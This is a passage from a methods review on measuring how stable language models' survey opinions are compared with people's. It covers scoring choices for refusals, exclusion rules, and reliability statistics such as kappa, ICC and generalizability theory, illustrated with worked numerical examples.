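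The two formats still give different results in newer models. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, asked Gemma 3 12B for its stance on 2,000 social media posts by politicians. The model answered five multiple-choice questions about each post, wrote a reply to it, and wrote a comment to go with a repost. Osman and colleagues excluded the 27% of posts on which fewer than four of the multiple-choice answers agreed. All three formats gave the same stance on 48.9% of the remaining posts, or 36% of all 2,000.

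Some disagreement of this kind can come from the judge, the second model that sorts the written replies into categories. Human annotators found that the judge was right about 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments. If a model opposes a policy in everything it writes, and a judge labels each text "oppose" 80% of the time and "neutral" the rest, two labels will differ 32% of the time even though the model's position never changed. Judge errors seem to have mattered less than this in Osman and colleagues' data. They inspected 30 posts on which the formats disagreed and found only three wrong labels, but 22 answers that expressed a weak or qualified view.

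A study can correct for a judge's errors if it knows how often they occur. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, did so when they gave 17 models questionnaires on authoritarian attitudes in both formats:

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If judges label 30% of replies authoritarian, catch 80% of those that are and wrongly flag 10% of the others, the true share is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 29%. This correction can leave a lot of uncertainty. For DeepSeek V3.2's free-text answers, it gave 16.7%, with an interval from 7.4% to 35.7%. It corrects only the total and doesn't identify the mislabelled replies, so it is enough for measuring net change but not gross change.

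Researchers disagree about whether forced choice exaggerates or weakens the views that models express, and *GYROval* (2026) cites studies on both sides. A comparison can avoid the question by using the same format for people and models. If the model writes freely, people should too, and the same judge should sort all the replies without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them.

### How much of the sensitivity came from scoring

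Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from rigid scoring. They gave seven models six tests with correct answers, using 12 prompt templates for each test. The templates differed in details such as the wording of the instruction and whether the options had letters or numbers. They scored five of the tests in two ways. The traditional method was to compare the probabilities of the options or match the reply against the expected text. The other was to use Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

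On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under traditional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The judge reduced the standard deviation to half a point. It also made the ranking of four open models more consistent, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a much harder science test. On a mathematics test where the traditional method already recognised equivalent expressions, the correlation for all seven models was 0.96 with or without the judge, so a judge is unnecessary if the matching rule is good enough.

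These results apply only partly to opinions. For a factual question, the judge checks whether the reply matches a known correct answer, but for an opinion question it has to decide which option the reply fits, and "it depends on the country" may fit none. Scoring for correctness also hides changes from one wrong answer to another, because both are marked wrong, whereas a switch between two opinions would count as a change of opinion.

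Overall accuracy can also stay stable while a model's correctness on single questions changes. Human annotators checked Gemma 2's replies to 50 ARC-Challenge questions and found that its correctness changed with the template on seven of them. Across samples from all six tests, its correctness changed on 27% of questions. Hua and colleagues have good evidence that rigid scoring exaggerates differences in accuracy, but their results are less informative about how often a model would change a single opinion.

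### Refusals, neutral answers and "don't know"

Even when every reply is read correctly, researchers must decide how to score those that take no position. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, counts them as refusals and notes that other studies typically score a refusal at the midpoint of the scale. With midpoint scoring, a system that refuses every user, one that always gives a balanced answer, and one that agrees with each user could all average 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 for views on abortion.

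In Timoneda's experiment, which covered six systems and 7,500 conversations, the user sometimes affected whether a system answered. On abortion, Claude Opus 4.8 took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users but with almost no other users. A study that excluded refusals would miss this difference.

The next example shows how the decision affects a stability figure. A model and a group of people each give 100 pairs of answers to repeated questions. "No answer" means a refusal from the model and a refusal or "don't know" from a person.

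| Pair of answers | Model | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same answer twice | 60 | 76 |
| Two different answers | 10 | 18 |
| An answer once and no answer once | 20 | 4 |
| No answer twice | 10 | 2 |

Suppose the model gave only one answer in 20 pairs, and people gave only one in 4. That answer was the middle option in 8 of the model's pairs and 2 of the people's. Retest disagreement then depends on how the researcher counts the missing answers.

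| Treatment of "no answer" | Model | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As a category of its own, so that answering only once is a change | 30% | 22% |
| As missing, so that the pair drops out | 14% | 19% |
| As the middle option | 22% | 20% |

The model looks less stable than people under the first rule, more stable under the second and about the same under the third. A model that refused every question would have a retest disagreement of 0% under the first and third rules and no figure under the second.

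A real case of this appears in the data of Osman and colleagues, who measured how well answers agreed across the five multiple-choice questions, with and without "neutral" and "not sure", for models before and after instruction training.

| Model | All answers | Without "neutral" and "not sure" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 60.8% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-trained | 49.5% | 68.2% |
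| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 56.5% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instruction-trained | 54.2% | 70.3% |

Training seems to make both models less consistent when all answers are included. When neutral answers are excluded, Gemma's consistency is unchanged and Qwen's increases. Training raised the share of neutral answers from 3.1% to 22.1% in Gemma and from 5.1% to 16.2% in Qwen, so a lot of the inconsistency was the models switching between taking a side and staying neutral.

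Researchers who study people make similar decisions. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment, treats refusals as missing and gives "don't know" the median value on most scales. On yes-or-no questions, it counts "don't know" as zero, the same as "no", so someone who says "don't know" in March and "no" in April is recorded as unchanged. Offering a "don't know" option can also make people look more stable. In the earlier illustration of Converse's theory, where 70% of people tossed a coin, 65% of answers matched. If half of the coin-tossers chose "don't know" and the researcher dropped them, 73% of the remaining answers would match.

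Dropping unanswered questions also changes which topics a comparison covers. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared models with respondents to the European Social Survey. People most often declined to place themselves on a left–right scale (14.9%) or to say how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work (13.2%). At least one model refused each of these questions completely, so the main analysis left both out. This keeps the questions the same for people and models but excludes some of the most sensitive ones.

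Researchers can sometimes avoid refusals by changing the task. *POW* (2025) had models write an essay on each Political Compass statement and an assessor rate the essay, which produces fewer refusals. For a fair comparison, people would have to write essays too. It is simpler to report two figures: how often the respondent switched between answering and not answering, and how often the answer changed when the respondent answered both times. In the example above, these are 20% and 14% for the model, and 4% and 19% for people.

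### Who and what gets excluded

Researchers usually use different rules to clean human and model data. They may drop people who fail an attention check, such as an instruction to tick a particular box, or who answer too fast, as Webson and colleagues did. Some recruit only online workers with high approval ratings from earlier tasks. These rules should make the human sample more consistent, because careless people give the same answer twice mostly by chance.

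Researchers studying models tend to drop replies that their software can't read. Li and colleagues, for instance, analysed only valid answers. Others exclude whole models, as *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) did in a plot when a model declined to give percentages or gave them in a form that didn't fit the answer categories. If a model is more likely to give unreadable replies to questions on which its answers are unstable, dropping those replies removes the least stable part of the data.

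Suppose 100 people answer a set of four-option questions twice. Ninety answer carefully and repeat 80% of their answers, while the other ten click at random and repeat 25%. A model also answers 100 such questions twice. It repeats 85% of its answers on 80 of the questions but only 30% on the other 20, where half of its replies are too wordy for the software to classify. A human reader could still tell which option each of these wordy replies favours.

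| Share of answers repeated | Before exclusions | After exclusions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 74.5% | 80% |
| Model | 74% | 82% |

People and the model are about equally stable before exclusions, and still close after exclusions from both datasets. But cleaning only the human data makes people look 6 points steadier than the model, and cleaning only the model's data makes the model look more than 7 points steadier than people.

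Excluding inattentive people is reasonable in a study of whether models have opinions as people do, since random clicks don't express a view. It is less reasonable if the model is supposed to replace ordinary survey respondents, some of whom click at random. Excluding refusals requires more caution than excluding random clicks, since models often refuse because of the question's subject.

Researchers should therefore report results before and after exclusions, for people and for models, with the number of cases each rule removed. A minimum approval rating screens people out before they answer, so researchers can't report results that include them, but they can state the threshold. They can also calculate how far the missing answers could move the result, by assuming first that every incomplete pair would have matched and then that none would. In the example with refusals, the model's disagreement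 could be anywhere from 10% to 40% and people's from 18% to 24%. Because the ranges overlap, researchers can't tell from these data which side would have been steadier if everyone had answered.

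## Choosing the statistic

A study can summarize its answers with statistics that count how often they match, measure how far they move, or measure how well repeated answers tell respondents apart. The same answers can look stable by one statistic and unstable by another. Several statistics also mean something different for a person who answered twice than for a model that answered a hundred times.

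### How often answers match

**Percent agreement** is the share of questions to which a respondent gives the same answer twice. If a respondent answers one question m times and picks option k on nₖ of those occasions, the researcher can use every possible pair of answers:

agreement = Σₖ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / (m(m − 1))

This agreement rate equals 1 minus the retest disagreement when the wording stays the same. Its average doesn't depend on the number of answers per question, m, so a researcher can compare a person's two answers with a model's hundred, provided both answered the same questions with the same options. The average does depend on the number of options, since random answers match 50% of the time with two options and 14% with seven.

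Agreement also takes no account of distance. A move from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as much as a move to "strongly disagree". Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, gives partial credit for near misses on ordered scales. If two answers have scores s₁ and s₂, and the ends of the scale are D points apart, their agreement is:

1 − |s₁ − s₂| / D

Partial credit makes consistency scores harder to compare across tasks. Liu had two models sort 500 questions into six unordered types and rate 1,200 statements on six levels of truthfulness. The models were more consistent on truthfulness, which Liu attributes to that task's reliance on factual knowledge. But random answers would score 0.17 on the question types and, with partial credit, 0.61 on the truthfulness ratings. If Liu used partial credit for the ratings, as the method implies, some of the difference between the tasks comes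 from the scoring formula.

**Modal share** is the proportion of a respondent's answers that fall on the most common option (the largest nₖ divided by m). Kamal and colleagues used it for their consistency scores. It is easy to explain, but it depends on the number of answers as well as the number of options. The next table gives the average modal share of a respondent who answers at random.

| Answers to the question | Two options | Four options |
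| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 75% | 63% |
| 5 | 69% | 50% |
| 24 | 58% | 36% |

A person who answered by tossing a coin in each of two interviews would have an average modal share of 75%, while a model that did the same over 24 variants would average 58%. Modal share is therefore comparable between a person and a model only if both gave the same number of answers.

Confusing modal share with agreement causes a similar error. DeepSeek Reasoner gave its majority answer about 91% of the time across five paraphrases, while Park and colleagues' participants repeated 81.25% of their answers, so the model seems ten points more consistent. But if 45% of its questions had one odd answer out of five and the rest had none, two of its answers to the same question would match 82% of the time on average, and nearly all of the apparent gap would come from the choice of statistic. This doesn't show that the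 model and the participants were equally stable, because they answered different questions.

### Agreement beyond chance

**Kappa** compares observed agreement, A, with the agreement expected by chance, C:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

To get C, the researcher multiplies each option's share of the answers the first time by its share the second time, then adds up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when answers match only as often as expected by chance.

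Suppose a respondent answers the same question repeatedly and independently, saying "agree" 95% of the time and "disagree" 5% of the time. Two answers match with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. Kappa's formula calculates chance agreement from the same two percentages, so chance agreement is also 90.5% and kappa is 0. A respondent who tossed a coin would agree with itself 50% of the time and would also get a kappa of 0. For independent answers to a single question, kappa averages about 0 no matter how steady the respondent is.

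Now suppose the respondent answers 100 statements, choosing "agree" 95% of the time on half of them and "disagree" 95% of the time on the other half. Agreement is still 90.5%, but chance agreement is now 50%, so kappa is 0.81. The respondent is as noisy on every statement as before, and only the mix of statements has changed.

Researchers can use a low kappa as a warning that high agreement may be weak evidence about a model's answers to the separate questions. For example, a model that disagrees with nearly every statement will agree with itself almost automatically. But kappa is a poor measure of noise, and it often means different things for people and models because researchers usually calculate it for people across many respondents to one question, and for a model across many questions. Chance agreement then depends on how divided the public is for people, and on how varied the questions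 are for a model.

To correct only for the number of options, K, a researcher can replace C with 1/K. With two options, 90.5% agreement then becomes 0.81, whether or not most of the answers are the same.

### How far answers move

The **standard deviation within a respondent** measures noise in scale points. For m answers to one question:

s = √(Σ(xⱼ − x̄)² / (m − 1))

If each person answers twice, the researcher can estimate the standard deviation within a person by pooling everyone's changes. The formula is √(mean of d² / 2), where d is the difference between a person's two answers. For example, if 70 out of 100 people repeat their answer, 25 move by one point and 5 move by two, the mean of d² is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.47 points. This can be compared directly with a model's standard deviation on the same scale, though the human figure will include any real change in opinion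 between the interviews.

The standard deviation treats all steps on the scale as equal, and it tends to be smaller near the ends, where answers can vary in only one direction. This can make people's opinions look more stable than models' when people choose the ends more often. In the Lithuanian workplace survey used in *Plausible but Not Valid*, people chose an end of the scale for 27% of their answers, while models simulating those people chose one for about 5%.

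**Entropy** measures how evenly answers spread over the options. If pₖ is the share of answers that fall on option k:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Entropy, unlike the standard deviation, doesn't depend on the order of the options, so the two can rank the same respondents differently. The table shows three respondents on a five-point scale, where 5 is "strongly agree".

| Respondent's answers | Agreement | Modal share | Entropy | Standard deviation |
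| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 half the time, 5 half the time | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bits | 0.5 |
| 1 half the time, 5 half the time | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bits | 2.0 |
| 4 on 90% of occasions, 1 on the other 10% | 82% | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.9 |

The respondent who wavers between the top two options has the lowest standard deviation, but the respondent in the last row is steadier by every other measure. Someone who needs to know how often a model will reverse its position would rank respondents by standard deviation, or count how often two answers fall on opposite sides of the midpoint.

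Estimating entropy also requires many answers. With only two, the estimate is either 0 or 1 bit, so its average equals the disagreement rate. For the respondent in the last row, the estimate would average 0.18 bits, while the true value is 0.47. A person interviewed twice will therefore look steadier than a model with the same answer probabilities that is asked a hundred times.

*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) reports entropies for 31 models that answered the Lithuanian survey 20 times for each persona. Converted to bits, the median was 0.46, compared with 1.96 for a sample of real people. The researchers use these figures to explain why a persona's repeated answers predict the real person's answer badly, and the comparison is sound for that purpose. But each person answered only once, so the 1.96 measures how much answers vary between people.

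**Wasserstein distance** compares two whole distributions, such as the answers to two wordings. Let Fₖ and Gₖ be the shares of answers at or below option k under each wording. On a scale with K options one point apart:

W = |F₁ − G₁| + |F₂ − G₂| + … + |Fₖ₋₁ − Gₖ₋₁|, where the last term has k = K

W is the smallest average distance, in scale points, that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a rewording moves everyone from "agree" to "strongly agree", W is 1, and if it moves everyone to "strongly disagree", W is 3. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which several earlier studies used, is at its maximum in both cases because it doesn't account for the order of the answers.

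Wasserstein distance measures only the net change between two groups. When it is calculated for an individual, it also depends on how many answers that individual gives. For example, a person and a model might both be evenly split between "agree" and "strongly agree" under both wordings. If the model is asked each wording 1,000 times, its distance will be close to 0. If the person answers each wording once, their distance will average 0.5, even though the wording has no effect on them.

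### Correlation and uniform shifts

A **test-retest correlation** requires several respondents. If xᵢ and yᵢ are respondent i's first and second answers:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

The correlation formula subtracts each occasion's average, so a shift that affects everyone equally doesn't change the result. If five people answer 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in March and 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 in April, the correlation is 1 although every answer has changed. Such a shift is unusual between two ordinary interviews but more likely with personas, since they all share one model.

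*Plausible but Not Valid* gives an example of a correlation that does not show the size of a change. Models answered 68 questions for 30 personas in Lithuanian and again in English, and the researchers correlated the average answers to each question between the two languages. MiniMax M2.7 and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same correlation, 0.906 and 0.909, but MiniMax's averages differed between the languages by 0.38 points and Claude's by 0.19. When models answered twice in the same language, the averages differed by about 0.05 points.

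That correlation is calculated across questions, whereas a human retest correlation is usually calculated across people. A correlation across questions can be high just because some statements are easier to agree with than others. A study with only one respondent, such as a model without personas, can calculate a correlation across questions but should not compare it with a human panel's correlation across people.

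A study should report the size of a shift in scale points or in human standard deviations. Many studies instead report a paired Cohen's d, which divides the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts across respondents. This can reverse the ranking of models by size of shift. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed the education level in each persona and measured the effect on ordinary models, which write text, and on "decision models", which return a probability for every point on the scale. The typical text-writing model shifted by 0.32 human standard deviations and the typical decision model by 0.22, but paired d was 0.68 for the text-writing model and 1.06 for the decision model. Decision models have little noise, and their answers shifted by the same amount for nearly every persona, so the standard deviation of their shifts was small.

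### The intraclass correlation

The **intraclass correlation**, or ICC, is the reliability ratio from classical test theory, the share of variance that lies between respondents:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b is the standard deviation of respondents' true positions, and σ_w is the standard deviation of repeated answers within one respondent. Suppose σ_w is 0.5 points in two groups, so that respondents are equally noisy in both. In the first group σ_b is 1.2, and in the second it is 0.4:

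1.2² / (1.2² + 0.5²) = 1.44 / 1.69 = 0.85

0.4² / (0.4² + 0.5²) = 0.16 / 0.41 = 0.39

The first group has a higher ICC only because its members disagree more with each other, but a reader who saw only the ICCs would think its members far steadier. When a model answers as different personas, the amount of disagreement also depends on how strongly the persona descriptions affect its answers.

Researchers estimate the simplest version, ICC(1), from the variance of respondents' averages and the variance within respondents. If B is m times the variance of the averages, and V is the average variance within respondents:

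ICC(1) = (B − V) / (B + (m − 1)V)

Unlike a correlation, ICC(1) falls when everyone's answers shift by the same amount. If respondents' answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, contain no noise, and all rise by one point at the second interview, the correlation is 1 and ICC(1) is about 0.70.

The result also depends on how the study turns probabilities into answers. The decision model Decider v1 27B returned identical probabilities when Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė sent it 20 personas a second time. Rounding its expected score to the nearest option gave the same answers both times, for an ICC of 1. But only about 2% of the variance in its probabilities lay between personas. If the researchers had drawn each answer at random from those probabilities, the ICC of single answers would have been about 0.02.

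Some studies report the reliability of an average over all runs instead of a single run. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a model with an ICC of 0.52 for a single run has an ICC of 0.96 for the average of 20 runs. The higher figure is correct for someone who will always average 20 runs, but it isn't comparable with the reliability of a person's single answer.

### Thirty personas, each asked twenty times

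*Plausible but Not Valid* reports the largest retest of this kind. Mantas Lukauskas and Viktorija Šarkauskaitė took 30 of the 263 Lithuanian employees in their survey and described each to a model in a profile of 11 fields, such as age, education and position. The model then answered all 68 questions about work and organisational change as that person, in one reply. They repeated this 20 times for each profile, with a fresh random seed each time, and calculated ICC(1) for scale scores, which average several questions each.

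The ICCs ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for GPT-5.4 and three others, with a median of 0.87. According to the paper, 23 of 31 models were at or above 0.78, a pooled value from published human retests. The paper's table lists 22 of 30 because it omits a model with too few complete repeats. The researchers conclude that most models are at least as reliable on a retest as a real person.

The variance between respondents came from the profiles. On the statement "I don't like changes", a persona's average answer correlated at only 0.05 with the answer of the employee it was based on, but at −0.72 with one field of the profile, the employee's rating of how relevant recent changes were to them. Among the employees, that rating correlated with their own answers at −0.14. Much of the variance that counts as reliable therefore came from a consistent reaction to one line of the prompt.

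This probably didn't inflate the ICCs, because the personas differed less than people do. On the same statement, the standard deviation between personas averaged 0.55 points, compared with 0.83 between the 30 employees. GPT-5.4-mini was the most extreme case. It answered 2 on the five-point scale in 552 of 560 replies, so at least 97% of its pairs of answers matched. If the other eight replies were each one point away, its ICC on this statement was only about 0.3, because its personas barely differed.

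GPT-5.4-mini had an ICC of 0.67 across all its scales, the fourth lowest and below the human ICC of 0.78, but its noise seems to have been smaller than people's in absolute terms. A human ICC of 0.78 means that noise within a person is √0.22, or 0.47, of the standard deviation across people. The spread of GPT-5.4-mini's answers to a typical question was 28% of the human spread. If its scale scores were compressed to the same degree, its noise was 0.28 × √0.33, or about 0.16 human standard deviations, a third of a person's. The low variance between its respondents thus seems to have made the model look less steady than it was.

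The comparison also favours the models because the human figure probably reflects some real change in opinion. If people's true positions in the published studies correlated at 0.95 between interviews, the human figure without real change would be 0.78 / 0.95, or 0.82. Only 18 of the 30 listed models reach that.

The models received an identical prompt on every run, so the ICCs don't measure the effect of rewording. Llama 4 Maverick had a respectable ICC of 0.87, but when the researchers split the questionnaire into 12 separate requests, its scale scores shifted more than those of the other four models they tested, with an average paired d of 1.26. Some of that effect size may reflect how uniformly its personas moved.

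Another weakness of the human value is that it comes from other studies. The 263 employees answered once, in the spring of 2020, so nobody knows their ICC on these scales. The samples behind the 0.78 may also have been more or less varied than this one. The study is good evidence that most models give a persona nearly the same scale scores when the prompt stays the same. The researchers would have to interview the employees again to show that the models are steadier than they are.

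Reliability can be high even when a mistake affects every run. The paper's first version didn't reverse the models' answers to 13 negatively worded questions before comparing them with people's. Correcting this moved GPT-5.4-mini from first to tenth place in similarity to people. According to Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, the retest results did not depend on the correction.

### Scores within and across prompts

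All the statistics above can compare repeated answers to one prompt or answers to several rewordings of it. Barrie and colleagues score text classification both ways and call the results intra-prompt and inter-prompt stability scores. Their software generates the rewordings automatically, and they tested it on about 3.1 million classifications across 12 tasks from six datasets.

Reporting both the within-prompt and across-prompt scores helps separate sensitivity to wording from noise. Suppose one model scores 0.95 within a prompt and 0.80 across prompts, while another scores 0.80 and 0.78. Their across-prompt scores are similar, but rewording lowers the first model's score by 0.15 and the second's by only 0.02. The first model is therefore sensitive to wording, while the second's disagreement is mostly noise that appears even when the prompt stays the same. If the scores are plain agreement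 rates on the same texts, the gap between a model's two scores is its excess disagreement. With kappa or an ICC, the gap also depends on how varied the texts or respondents are.

Barrie and colleagues suggest using the scores to diagnose the causes of instability. If a model is consistently unstable, the instructions may be ambiguous, the texts messy or the concept poorly defined. If it is much less stable than another model on the same task, the model's ability is the more likely cause. Automatic rewording can also lower a score, since the software may change the prompt's meaning.

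Liu measures only agreement across prompts, using 20 wordings at temperature 0, where random noise should be small. GPT-4o mini classified between 54.6% and 80.8% of the 500 questions correctly, depending on the wording, so the best and worst wordings must have produced different labels for at least 26% of the questions.

For each set of wordings, Liu reports the average agreement over all pairs of prompts and its standard deviation. The average alone can hide a single bad prompt. If 19 prompts always agree with each other and the twentieth never agrees with any of them, average agreement over the 190 pairs is 0.90. It would also be 0.90 if every pair disagreed on a tenth of the texts. The standard deviation is about 0.30 in the first case and 0 in the second. Rewriting the bad prompt would solve the first problem, but rewriting one prompt would not solve the second.

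Liu judges the results against a rule of thumb that disagreement above about 20% between human coders is a problem. That standard is reasonable for a model that replaces a team of coders, but it isn't a baseline for one person's sensitivity to wording, because different coders disagree even when they read identical instructions. A comparable human baseline would come from one coder who labels the same texts under several wordings.

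### Matching statistics to claims

The table lists again the four claims that a study of stability might support. For the first three, people and models should answer the same questions, with the same options and the same number of repeats.

| Claim | Main statistic | Report with it | Likely to mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model has opinions in the sense people do | Percent agreement within individuals, for repeated and for reworded questions | Standard deviation within a respondent, if the options have an order | Kappa, or an ICC across personas |
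| A model can stand in for survey respondents | ICC across personas and across people | Standard deviations between and within respondents, and Wasserstein distance between the two groups' answers | An ICC without the standard deviations |
| A questionnaire score is a sound measurement | ICC of the score among the respondents the study is about | Standard deviation of the score within a respondent, and the average shift between versions | A correlation alone, or agreement on single answers |
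| A user will get the same answer tomorrow | Percent agreement between complete runs at the product's default settings | How often two answers fall on opposite sides of the midpoint | Any figure divided by people's own consistency |

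## A matched study worked through with numbers

In a matched study, people and models answer the same questions, in the same wordings, on the same two dates. Suppose a researcher has 20 yes-or-no questions and two wordings of each, A and B, which judges have accepted as equivalent. Three hundred people answer all 20 questions on one day and again two weeks later, seeing only one wording of each question per session. For every person and question, a computer randomly picks one of four sequences: A then A, B then B, A then B, or B then A.

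Pairs of answers to the same wording give the retest disagreement, and pairs of answers to different wordings give the cross-wording disagreement. The model answers each wording 100 times on each date, in separate conversations, and the researcher pairs its answers across the two dates in the same way. Asking on both dates can also reveal a model update. With more than two wordings, the researcher repeats half the questions unchanged in the second session and asks the other half in a different wording.

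Both kinds of pair are two weeks apart, so changes of mind affect both. Write p_A1 for a person's chance of saying "yes" to wording A in the first session, and so on. Subtracting the average disagreement of the same-wording pairs from that of the mixed pairs gives:

excess disagreement = (p_A1 − p_B1) × (p_A2 − p_B2)

Suppose a woman's chance of saying "yes" is 60% with wording A and 50% with B. A speech then wins her over a little, and two weeks later the chances are 80% and 70%. Her mixed pairs differ 48% of the time and her same-wording pairs 47%. The excess is 0.01, exactly what a steady 10-point wording effect should give, so her change of mind hasn't affected it. A study that gave everyone A, then B, then A again on three evenly spaced days would not cancel out changes of mind in this way, because the retest pairs would be twice as far apart in time as the mixed ones.

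### Splitting the variance

Classical test theory uses a single error term for all differences between an answer and the respondent's true position. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed from 1963, divides that error by source. Each source is called a facet. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) defines a facet as a set of similar conditions of measurement. The matched study has three facets: items, wordings and occasions. An answer is the overall average plus effects for the respondent, each facet and each combination of these. If these effects are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the total variance.

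| Source of variance | What it means for opinions |
| --- | --- |
| Respondent | Some respondents say "yes" more than others across all questions |
| Item | Some questions get more "yes" answers than others |
| Wording | One wording of a question gets more "yes" answers from everybody |
| Occasion | Everybody says "yes" more on one date |
| Respondent × item | The respondent has a particular view on this question |
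| Respondent × wording | A wording moves this respondent more, or less, than it moves others |
| Respondent × occasion | The respondent is in an agreeable mood that day |
| Respondent × item × occasion | The respondent has changed position on this question |
| Remainder | Noise, and combinations that the study can't separate from it |

Wording A of one question is unrelated to wording A of another, so wordings are "nested" in questions. A reworded general instruction is "crossed" with questions because it comes before every one of them. In the matched study, each person answers each question only once per session, so the researcher can't separate changes of position from noise. The researcher can separate them for the model because it answers many times.

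The researcher decides which sources of variation count as error. In Brennan's invented example, students write three essays on set topics and two raters mark each one. The same marks have a reliability of 0.74 if another test might use different topics, and 0.88 if every test would use the same three. A study that reports a high reliability after giving a model a single wording has, in effect, treated that wording as fixed, just as the 0.88 calculation treats the topics as fixed.

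Zheng (2023), in *Opinion Instability and Measurement Errors*, applied the theory to real opinions. In five surveys between 1996 and 2000, students at the University of California, Los Angeles used a seven-point scale to rate eight statements on subjects such as immigration and affirmative action. For the 172 white students, the variance between persons was 0.45, the person × item variance was 0.28 and the remaining variance was 1.56. Zheng wanted to measure a general political leaning, so the person × item variance counted as error. A single answer therefore had a reliability of 0.45 / 2.29, or 0.20. Averaging two statements over two surveys raised the reliability to 0.46.

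For a study of opinions on particular questions, the 0.28 is part of what the researcher wants to measure, so the reliability of one answer becomes 0.73 / 2.29, or 0.32. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, describe a principle of symmetry, under which any facet can become the object of study. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) applies this principle to language models, with the combination of item and observation as the object of study and the model and the prompt as sources of error.

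Among Zheng's 255 Asian American students, a single answer had a reliability of only 0.08. Zheng attributes the gap between them and the white students partly to larger measurement errors, but the remaining variance was 1.55, almost the same as for the white students. The person × item variance was slightly smaller, once two row labels that seem to have been swapped are corrected. Reliability was low mainly because the Asian American students differed less from one another, with a variance between persons of 0.15, so it doesn't show that their answers were noisier.

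If yes-or-no answers are scored 1 and 0, a respondent's disagreement rates convert directly to variances. Retest disagreement is twice the variance among the respondent's answers to one wording. Excess disagreement is twice the variance added by changing the wording, whether the change affects everyone's answers or only that respondent's.

### The nearest existing study

Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, built most of the model side of this design. They crossed five personas with five variants each of the persona wording, the instruction, the item wording and the option symbols (such as 1–5, A–E or I–V), which gives 3,125 prompts per item. They tested 13 open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on two personality questionnaires, the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad. They read the probabilities of the five answer options at temperature 1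 instead of drawing answers, so there was no sampling noise.

On the Big Five Inventory, two supposedly equivalent prompts for the same persona gave answer distributions that were on average 0.50 to 1.05 scale points apart, depending on the model. In most models, changing the instruction or the option symbols shifted the answers more than rewording the item or the persona did.

Schwager and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation each of the five components explained by itself. They call the effects of the four prompt parts artifacts, because those parts shouldn't matter, and combine them in one figure:

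artifact share = variation explained by the four prompt parts / (that variation + variation explained by the persona)

A substantial fraction of items had an artifact share above 50%. Larger models had lower artifact shares on average, but some items were still above 50% even at 14 billion parameters. On the Short Dark Triad, the median item's artifact share was between 80% and 100% in most models.

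Crossing the 50% line is less damning than it sounds, because the artifact share combines four components and compares them with one. If all five mattered equally, the share would be 80%. If the persona explained 12% of the variation and each of the other four explained 4%, the share would be 16/28, or 57%, even though the persona explained three times as much as any other component. The share also depends on how sharply the personas differ. One of them is a 28-year-old who likes street photography, yoga and late-night coding, which is little basis for predicting whether she would manipulate people. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that thin descriptions like this may have made the artifacts look worse.

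Some variants also change more than the wording. The original persona sometimes puts off her financial reviews, while one variant has her under "the heavy weight of economic pressure". These differences can't explain the main result, because rewording the persona was among the changes with the least effect. The large effect of option symbols is harder to attribute to a change in meaning, since replacing "1" with "I" doesn't alter what the options mean.

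No people took part, so nobody knows what the artifact share would be for five real respondents. Researchers could find out by giving people questionnaires with the same instructions and option symbols. Schwager and colleagues also say they can't tell whether large commercial models have the same problem. Their models answered many wordings on one occasion and Zheng's students answered one wording on five occasions, but a matched study needs multiple wordings and multiple occasions.

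### Twenty invented questions

The following numbers are invented. A model answers 20 yes-or-no questions, each in two wordings, at temperature 1. The table groups the questions by the model's chance of saying "yes".

| Questions | "Yes" to A | "Yes" to B | Retest disagreement | Cross-wording disagreement | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |
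| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Average of all 20 | | | 0.142 | 0.182 | 0.040 |

At temperature 0, the model answers "yes" to both wordings of the first 16 questions. For the last four, it answers "yes" to wording A and "no" to wording B. Its retest disagreement is 0, its cross-wording disagreement is 4/20, or 0.20, and its excess is also 0.20.

Suppose the people in the study have a retest disagreement of 0.17, a cross-wording disagreement of 0.19 and so an excess of 0.02.

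| Measure | People | Model at temperature 1 | Model at temperature 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retest disagreement | 0.17 | 0.142: more stable than people | 0: more stable |
| Cross-wording disagreement | 0.19 | 0.182: more stable | 0.20: less stable |
| Excess disagreement | 0.02 | 0.040: less stable | 0.20: less stable |

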